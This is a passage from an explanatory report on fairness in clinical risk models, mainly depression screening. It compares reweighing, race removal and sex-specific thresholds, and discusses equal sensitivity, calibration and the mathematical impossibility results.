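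White patients were among the least likely to screen positive, so reweighing gave their data more weight, which Wong and colleagues warn may reintroduce bias against the other groups. The same method helped Black women in Park and colleagues' study but took away minority patients' advantage in Wong and colleagues' study. Reweighing removes any difference between groups in the labels. This moves the model closer to the truth if White women have more recorded depression only because they get more care, but further from it if the difference is real.

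A third team came to prefer removal. Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, were preparing a postpartum depression model for use at an urban academic medical centre in the United States. They compared five corrections at a threshold of 0.3. These are the results for 8,007 deliveries in 2019:

| Correction | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Non-White patients' sensitivity minus White patients' |
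|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.48 | −0.056 |
| Race inputs set to zero, no retraining | 0.96 | 0.54 | −0.009 |
| Race removed, model retrained | 0.94 | 0.70 | −0.045 |
| Reweighing with observed rates | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.056 |
| Reweighing with a published rate | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.030 |
| Race removed and reweighing with a published rate | 0.72 | 0.70 | −0.046 |

Reweighing reduced overall sensitivity by about a quarter and did little to narrow a gap that was already small. The AUC stayed at 0.96 or 0.97, so the reweighed models still ranked patients well, and a lower threshold might have recovered some of the missed cases.

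Setting the race inputs to zero in the finished model almost closed the gap. When Liu and colleagues retrained the model without race, it could shift weight to inputs correlated with race, and most of the gap came back. This difference between the methods appeared only in the 2019 data. In 2020 there was hardly any gap to correct, and in a separate network of hospitals both methods left a gap of about 0.02 in favour of non-White patients.

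Liu and colleagues chose to remove race and retrain the model, which kept sensitivity high and had a higher net benefit (a measure that weighs cases found against false alarms) than setting race to zero. The health system's reviewers had also doubted that clinicians could interpret or act on race if the software listed it among the main reasons for a patient's risk.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the rates of postpartum depression in their records reflected who received treatment. To try to correct for under-diagnosis, they also calculated weights from the published rate in the table, one birth in seven. That rate is only as good as the research behind it, but using it doesn't require assuming that the recorded rates are accurate.

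Research on treatment for opioid addiction suggests that adjusting thresholds can do harm if the method is free to change every group's threshold. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* compared threshold adjustment, reweighing and a correction applied during training, using four types of model. All three methods made the groups more equal, but threshold adjustment often did so by worsening the true- and false-positive rates of every group it compared. It also worked less well with a neural network, probably because most of the network's scores were close to 0 or 1, so moving a threshold would change few predictions. Dang and colleagues' version avoids the first problem because it never raises a threshold.

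There is still little evidence on corrections in everyday care. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2025 review, found only seven studies that had tried to reduce bias in existing models or datasets.

### The cost for men in UK Biobank

The formula allows a numerical comparison between lowering the threshold and reweighing. The table assumes, as before, that the UK Biobank model has an AUC of 0.80 for each sex and is calibrated for both before any correction. Thresholds are true risks, and counts are rounded and given per 1,000 women and per 1,000 men.

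| | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men | Cases found, women | Cases found, men | False alarms, women | False alarms, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 3.9% | 0.76 | 0.66 | 34 | 21 | 303 | 212 |
| Men's threshold lowered to 3.2% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 34 | 23 | 303 | 267 |
| Men's threshold lowered to 2.8% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 34 | 24 | 303 | 307 |
| Reweighing | 0.72 | 0.72 | 33 | 23 | 263 | 267 |

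The threshold for men would have to be lowered to about 2.8 per cent to match women's sensitivity. The model would then flag about 98 more men in every 1,000, of whom 3 would later have a recorded episode of depression and 94 or 95 would not. That is 29 false alarms for each additional case. Among all the men in the cohort, the model would identify about 700 more cases and produce about 20,000 more false alarms.

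A threshold of 3.2 per cent gives men the same sensitivity as the whole population, which is the goal of Dang and colleagues' method. It finds 2 more cases per 1,000 men but adds 54 false alarms, and it leaves a sensitivity gap of 0.04. Dang and colleagues' preprint gives a cut-off of 0.43 for men, which corresponds, with the usual class weights, to a true risk of about 3.0 per cent. The illustrative thresholds are therefore close to the one they used.

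With reweighing, the model would find about 430 more cases among men across the cohort and about 420 fewer among women. The total number of cases found would barely change, and the total number of false alarms would also change little, rising by about 2,000. Lowering the threshold for men instead leaves women's results unchanged, but gives many more healthy men a false alarm.

Balanced accuracy hides how many false alarms either correction adds, because it gives one percentage point of sensitivity the same value as one point of specificity, although UK Biobank has about 24 non-cases for every case. Lowering men's threshold to 2.8 per cent even raises their balanced accuracy slightly, from 0.721 to 0.723. A correction can therefore "preserve accuracy" in this sense while producing 29 false alarms for each additional case detected.

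Some of the men counted as false alarms may have depression that nobody recorded. But if the true rate among men were 4.0 per cent, and unrecorded cases looked like recorded ones, only about one of the 94 would have unrecorded depression.

Whether 29 false alarms are too many depends on what happens to the people the model flags. Liu and colleagues planned to offer education, a social-work referral or lifestyle advice, which they expected to do little harm, so they prioritized sensitivity. Dang and colleagues think that lower thresholds suit primary care, where a flag leads to further assessment, and that reweighing or the disparate impact remover may suit specialist care, where resources are limited and false positives matter more.

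### What better predictors and more data could add

Changing the threshold changes how many people a model flags, but not the order in which it ranks them. Better predictors could improve the ranking, so that the model identifies more depressed men without raising more false alarms. If the AUC among men in UK Biobank rose from 0.80 to 0.85, a threshold of about 3.3 per cent would raise sensitivity among men to 0.76, the current figure for women, without changing the number of false alarms among men.

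Liu and colleagues' model shows that the sensitivity gap can be small when a model ranks patients very well. In the 2019 data, the recorded rate of postpartum depression was about 14 per cent for White patients and 7 per cent for non-White patients, a larger ratio than the one between women and men in LONGSCAN. But the sensitivity gap was only 0.056 before any correction. With a threshold at the overall rate, the formula gives a gap of 0.06 for an AUC of 0.96 and 0.23 for an AUC of 0.80. Few models have an AUC near 0.96, however. Liu and colleagues' model predicted diagnoses and clinicians' notes, and its inputs included earlier mental-health problems and prescriptions.

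Dang and colleagues hope to add genetic and biological data, and protective factors such as temperament and support from someone close. To narrow the sex gap, these additions would need to improve how well the model ranks people by risk within each sex.

Adding data from an under-served group helps when a model has been trained on too few of that group's cases to learn what illness looks like in it. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* describes a striking example from outside mental health. A system for identifying skin burns was 83 to 88 per cent accurate when trained on images of either African or Caucasian patients and tested on the other group, and 99.5 per cent accurate when trained on both. Gains of this size are unlikely for depression, which has no equally visible sign. More data would also make group thresholds more reliable, but would not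 close a gap that comes from base rates alone. Adding a million men with the same recorded rate of depression would only make the model's estimate of that low rate more precise.

If the recorded rate is wrong, the model needs a better label. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* describes an American algorithm that selected patients for extra health care by predicting their future costs, which put Black patients at a disadvantage. When researchers changed the label to future illness, the share of Black patients who could benefit rose significantly. Similarly, a better label for depression would come from assessing a random sample of each group in the same way, including people who have never sought help. Researchers could then train and test the model on those results.

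## Should sensitivity be equal across groups?

Equal sensitivity is a sensible aim if a missed case does more harm in one group than in another, or if records understate how common illness is in a group. If neither is true, a single threshold treats people at the same risk alike, though sensitivity will usually differ between groups. The mathematical impossibility results don't settle which approach is right, because they rule out some combinations of fairness criteria but not equal sensitivity itself.

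### The case for equal sensitivity

Dang and colleagues chose equal opportunity as their main standard because they consider a missed case, which may go untreated, worse than a false alarm, which a clinician can correct. The clinicians they worked with agreed that a model should identify people at risk equally well in every group.

This argument supports a low threshold more clearly than it supports equal sensitivity. If misses are worse than false alarms, the threshold should be low for everyone, but sensitivity could still be 90 per cent for women and 80 per cent for men. Equal sensitivity requires the further premise that people who are ill have an equal claim to be found. That premise has some force. In the earlier calculation for UK Biobank, the model misses 34 per cent of depressed men and 24 per cent of depressed women, and a depressed man could fairly object that other men's good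 health should not count against him.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can reduce it by collecting better data. In screening, only part of the burden shifts. The clinic pays for the extra assessments, but healthy people in the same group have to go through them. In UK Biobank, about 29 healthy men would be assessed for each additional depressed man identified.

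Hardt and colleagues also acknowledge two limits. A model that flags nobody has the same error rates in every group, so equality is worth little unless the model is useful. And because the criterion depends only on labels, flags and group membership, it cannot distinguish between situations that produce the same numbers for different reasons, such as little depression in one group and much undiagnosed depression in another.

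### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that decision makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with similar risks similarly. The right threshold depends on costs and benefits. In a simple version for screening, each assessment costs C and each case found brings a benefit B. Assessing someone with risk p is worthwhile if pB is at least C, so

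threshold = C/B.

If finding one case justifies 25 assessments, the risk threshold for assessment is 4 per cent. The threshold is the same for women and men as long as the burden of an assessment and the benefit of finding a case are the same for both.

Equal sensitivity in the UK Biobank calculation required a threshold of 3.9 per cent for women and 2.8 per cent for men. A clinic using these thresholds would assess a man with a predicted risk of 3 per cent but not a woman with a predicted risk of 3.5 per cent. Holm (2024), in *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health*, describes the same choice for a hypothetical depression model. Its designers must accept either different predictions for men and women at the same estimated risk, or different error rates. Holm regards this as an ethical decision that they cannot settle with any amount of data.

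Another objection is that sensitivity depends partly on how many people in a group are obviously at high risk. Suppose a model flags 60 of the 100 depressed people in a group. If the group had another 40 depressed people at obviously high risk, the model would flag them all, and its sensitivity would rise from 60 to 71 per cent even though its decisions about the original 100 had not changed.

Applying the criterion to other groups also has odd results. In NHANES, sensitivity was much higher for people with low incomes than for people with high incomes, so a lower threshold for people with high incomes would bring the groups closer to equal opportunity. Few people would think justice requires this. Those who want equal sensitivity for women and men therefore need a reason to treat sex differently from income, such as a history of overlooked illness in one sex.

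A single threshold works only if the predicted risks are accurate, which can require using a protected attribute. In Broward County, Florida, COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, overstated women's risk because it ignored gender. Fewer than half of the women who scored 7 out of 10 reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men with the same score.

Calibration alone does not make risk estimates accurate enough. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that judges applicants only by their neighbourhood. Its estimates could be calibrated for every racial group, but the bank would still refuse loans to creditworthy people in poor areas.

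In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a sentencing case that Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a risk tool's use of gender because it made the estimates more accurate. The defendant had objected on due process grounds, and the court did not decide whether the tool violated equal protection. The case also concerned criminal justice, so it does not settle whether a health service may set a lower threshold for men to equalise sensitivity.

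### When a missed case does more harm in one group

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds may be justified if harms and benefits differ between groups. In UK Biobank, the thresholds that equalise sensitivity would be right if finding a depressed man were worth about 1.4 times as much as finding a depressed woman.

That is plausible. Rayner and colleagues' figures imply that about 21 per cent of men and 14 per cent of women with a history of depression or an anxiety disorder had never sought professional help. If screening benefits only people who would not otherwise seek help, the average benefit of finding a depressed man is 1.5 times that of finding a depressed woman. If the threshold for women is 3.9 per cent, the threshold for men should then be about 2.6 per cent, which would make sensitivity slightly higher for men (0.78) than for women (0.76).

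The estimate is rough because it assumes that men and women benefit equally once a model has flagged them, but Rayner and colleagues also found that men who sought help were less likely to receive treatment. Still, it shows that a lower threshold for men can be justified by weighing benefits and drawbacks, without treating equal sensitivity as a goal in itself.

### What the impossibility results prove

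The dispute over COMPAS prompted much of the mathematical work. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups.

Both findings can be true at once, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains. In any group with base rate p,

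false-positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × true-positive rate,

where PPV is the positive predictive value. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their true-positive and false-positive rates cannot both be equal. In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended, so equal PPVs made some difference in error rates unavoidable.

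It is still mathematically possible for a model to have equal sensitivity and equal PPV across groups with different base rates. Suppose the base rate is 20 per cent for women and 10 per cent for men, and a model has a sensitivity of 75 per cent and a PPV of 56 per cent for both. The formula then gives a false-positive rate of 15 per cent for women and 7 per cent for men, so the model would have to rank men more accurately than women.

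Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores before anyone applies a threshold. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Non-cases have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. Some simple algebra shows why. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, p. If cases have an average score of x and non-cases an average score of y, then p = px + (1 − p)y, which means that

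y = p(1 − x)/(1 − p).

If the base rates are 20 and 10 per cent and cases have an average score of 0.40 in both groups, non-cases average 0.15 in the first group and 0.07 in the second. The averages for non-cases can match only if prediction is perfect, with cases averaging 1 and non-cases averaging 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

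This theorem is about average scores, not the share of cases above a threshold, so it doesn't show that a calibrated model must have unequal sensitivity.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

Petersen and colleagues point out that calibrated scores can still give equal error rates across groups after thresholding, although people often misread these results as proof that they can't. The results show that, when base rates differ, calibrated scores cannot have the same distribution in every group both among cases and among non-cases.

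In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) prove that this is possible exactly when the groups can have the same true- and false-positive rates while meeting two conditions. In each group, the proportion of cases must be at least as high as the threshold among people who are flagged and below the threshold among those who are not.

The UK Biobank figures easily meet this condition if the AUC is 0.80 for each sex. Suppose a model flags women whose risk is at least 4.5 per cent and men whose risk is at least 3.2 per cent, then replaces each person's score with the depression rate among people of the same sex and flag status.

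| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Score of flagged people | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Score of everyone else | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 72% |
| False-positive rate | 28% | 28% |

These scores are calibrated, and a shared threshold of 3.9 per cent separates flagged from unflagged people of both sexes. But a woman whose original risk was 4.2 per cent has a score of 1.8 per cent, while a man whose original risk was 3.5 per cent has a score of 8.0 per cent. The shared threshold still corresponds to different thresholds of original risk for women and men, so this solution does not answer the objection to treating people at the same risk differently.

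Reich and Vijaykumar's method searches for the most accurate score that meets both criteria, so it would discard less information than this example does. They acknowledge that equalizing error rates still makes classifications somewhat less accurate than they could be, and that predictive values will differ between groups. Better inputs make it easier to meet both criteria. In a test on lending data, their method produced higher profits and more loans for creditworthy applicants than leaving out sensitive information did.

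### Equal calibration and equal ranking

Petersen and colleagues propose judging a risk model separately from the decisions people make with it, because thresholds may change or be unknown in advance, and clinicians may use a score without a fixed threshold. They consider a model fair if it is about equally informative for every group, meaning it is similarly well calibrated and similarly able to separate cases from non-cases in each. Both are necessary because a calibrated model can still be unable to distinguish cases from non-cases.

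By this standard, a UK Biobank model would be fair despite a sensitivity gap of 0.10 between the sexes, because it was calibrated for both and had an AUC of 0.80 for each. The Petersen team's own depression model would not be fair, because its AUC ranged from 0.6 to 0.75 across groups. The standard therefore focuses attention on the groups for which a model works poorly, where lowering the threshold to raise sensitivity would add many false positives.

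Requiring a model to rank people equally well in every group can also be unreasonable. Pfohl and colleagues found that even an ideal model can perform differently across groups, so a developer might be able to equalise AUCs only by making the model worse for the group in which it ranks people best. Calibration within each group is an easier requirement to defend, because the best possible model always achieves it if group membership is among the inputs. In Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, adding group membership generally improved net benefit where it carried extra information about the outcome, but often raised either sensitivity or specificity while lowering the other.

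### Cheap follow-up and scarce treatment

How much a gap in sensitivity matters depends partly on what happens after the model flags someone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-negative rates may be the priority for a screening test that leads to a second look, while calibration is essential for a score that a doctor interprets. For detention decisions, where a false positive can deprive someone of their freedom, it prioritizes equal false-positive rates.

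If the second look is a short questionnaire, C is small and the threshold should be low for everybody. At a threshold of 1 per cent, the normal-distribution formula gives sensitivities of 0.97 for women and 0.94 for men in UK Biobank, so the gap nearly disappears without separate thresholds. But the model would also flag about three-quarters of healthy women and two-thirds of healthy men. It would then be simpler to give everyone the questionnaire, which would remove the model's sensitivity gap.

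Scarce treatment creates the opposite problem. Petersen and colleagues show that choosing the people with the highest risks can leave a group under-represented even if the model is calibrated and ranks every group equally well. Suppose a service accepted only the UK Biobank participants with a predicted risk of at least 20 per cent, about 11,000 of 461,000. Sensitivity would be 0.21 for women and 0.13 for men, according to the formula. Men would get 29 per cent of the places, although they make up 38 per cent of the cases.

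The service could equalise sensitivity without adding places by raising the threshold for women and lowering it for men. It would then reach about 300 more of the men who go on to have depression and 350 fewer of the women, so the total reached would fall by only about 50, or 1 to 2 per cent. Under these assumptions, efficiency is a weak objection to equalising sensitivity. Whether the service can justify turning away women in favour of men at lower risk is a harder question.

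Petersen and colleagues suggest that a model could report both a risk estimate and a separate ranking for allocating places. This would keep the estimates accurate and make any adjustment between groups visible. They add that depression may be equally common in two groups but more severe in one, and that equalising access to a single service could deepen inequalities if a group already has worse access to other care.

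### When the recorded rates are wrong

The argument for a single threshold changes if services overlook illness more often in one group. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of both groups had depression, but doctors had diagnosed 80 per cent of cases in group A and 50 per cent in group B. A model trained on these diagnoses predicts the risk of diagnosis. If doctors overlook cases at random within each group, a predicted risk of 6.5 per cent corresponds to a true risk of depression of 8.1 per cent in group A and 13 per cent in group B.

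A shared threshold of 6.5 per cent is therefore stricter for group B. To treat people with the same true risk alike, the threshold for group B would have to be about 4.1 per cent. This would also equalise sensitivity, at 0.78, because the true base rates are the same, so the two positions lead to the same thresholds here.

Equal opportunity has a practical advantage in such cases. Random under-diagnosis distorts base rates, predicted risks and positive predictive values, but not measured sensitivity. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that training a model under an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best model for the true labels, even when the training data under-represent a group and mislabel some of its members. This result requires particular conditions on the data and the amount of bias. If they fail, the training may produce a model that flags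 nobody or everybody.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the proof to other kinds of data, provided that the best model for the true labels is robust and satisfies the fairness constraint. This is a substantial assumption for depression, because the best model may have unequal sensitivity if the true base rates differ between groups. Requiring equal sensitivity would then make the model less accurate on the true labels.

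The advantage also does not hold if undiagnosed cases differ from diagnosed ones, because measured sensitivity can then be equal across groups when true sensitivity is not. Choosing between the two positions therefore requires evidence about who goes undiagnosed, which cannot come from the model's training data.

### How often do published models report fairness?

Researchers rarely test published risk models against any of these criteria. In November 2023, Rountree and colleagues searched for influential papers on models that predict cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19. None of the 45 papers they selected (23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19) evaluated a fairness metric. Comparisons of AUC by sex or race were somewhat common, but they would not reveal a sensitivity gap caused by different base rates.

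The review covered only highly cited papers, none of them on mental health, so it does not show how often studies of depression models report fairness. Rountree and colleagues attribute the lack of reporting to unclear guidance and a shortage of diverse data. In 13 of the 14 cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, one group made up more than half of the study population.

In *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions*, Kaat, Campagna and colleagues (2026) tested a model on toddlers already receiving support for developmental delays and compared its performance by sex, race or ethnicity, and cognitive level. They reported five fairness criteria because such criteria can conflict. These included differences in accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, and ratios of predictive values.

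The results depended on the criterion. False positives were more common in advantaged groups. Kaat and colleagues say this may mean that the model under-identifies autism in minority groups. But only 41 of the 213 children in the validation sample did not have autism, and specificity was above 75 per cent, so there were at most ten false positives to compare between groups.
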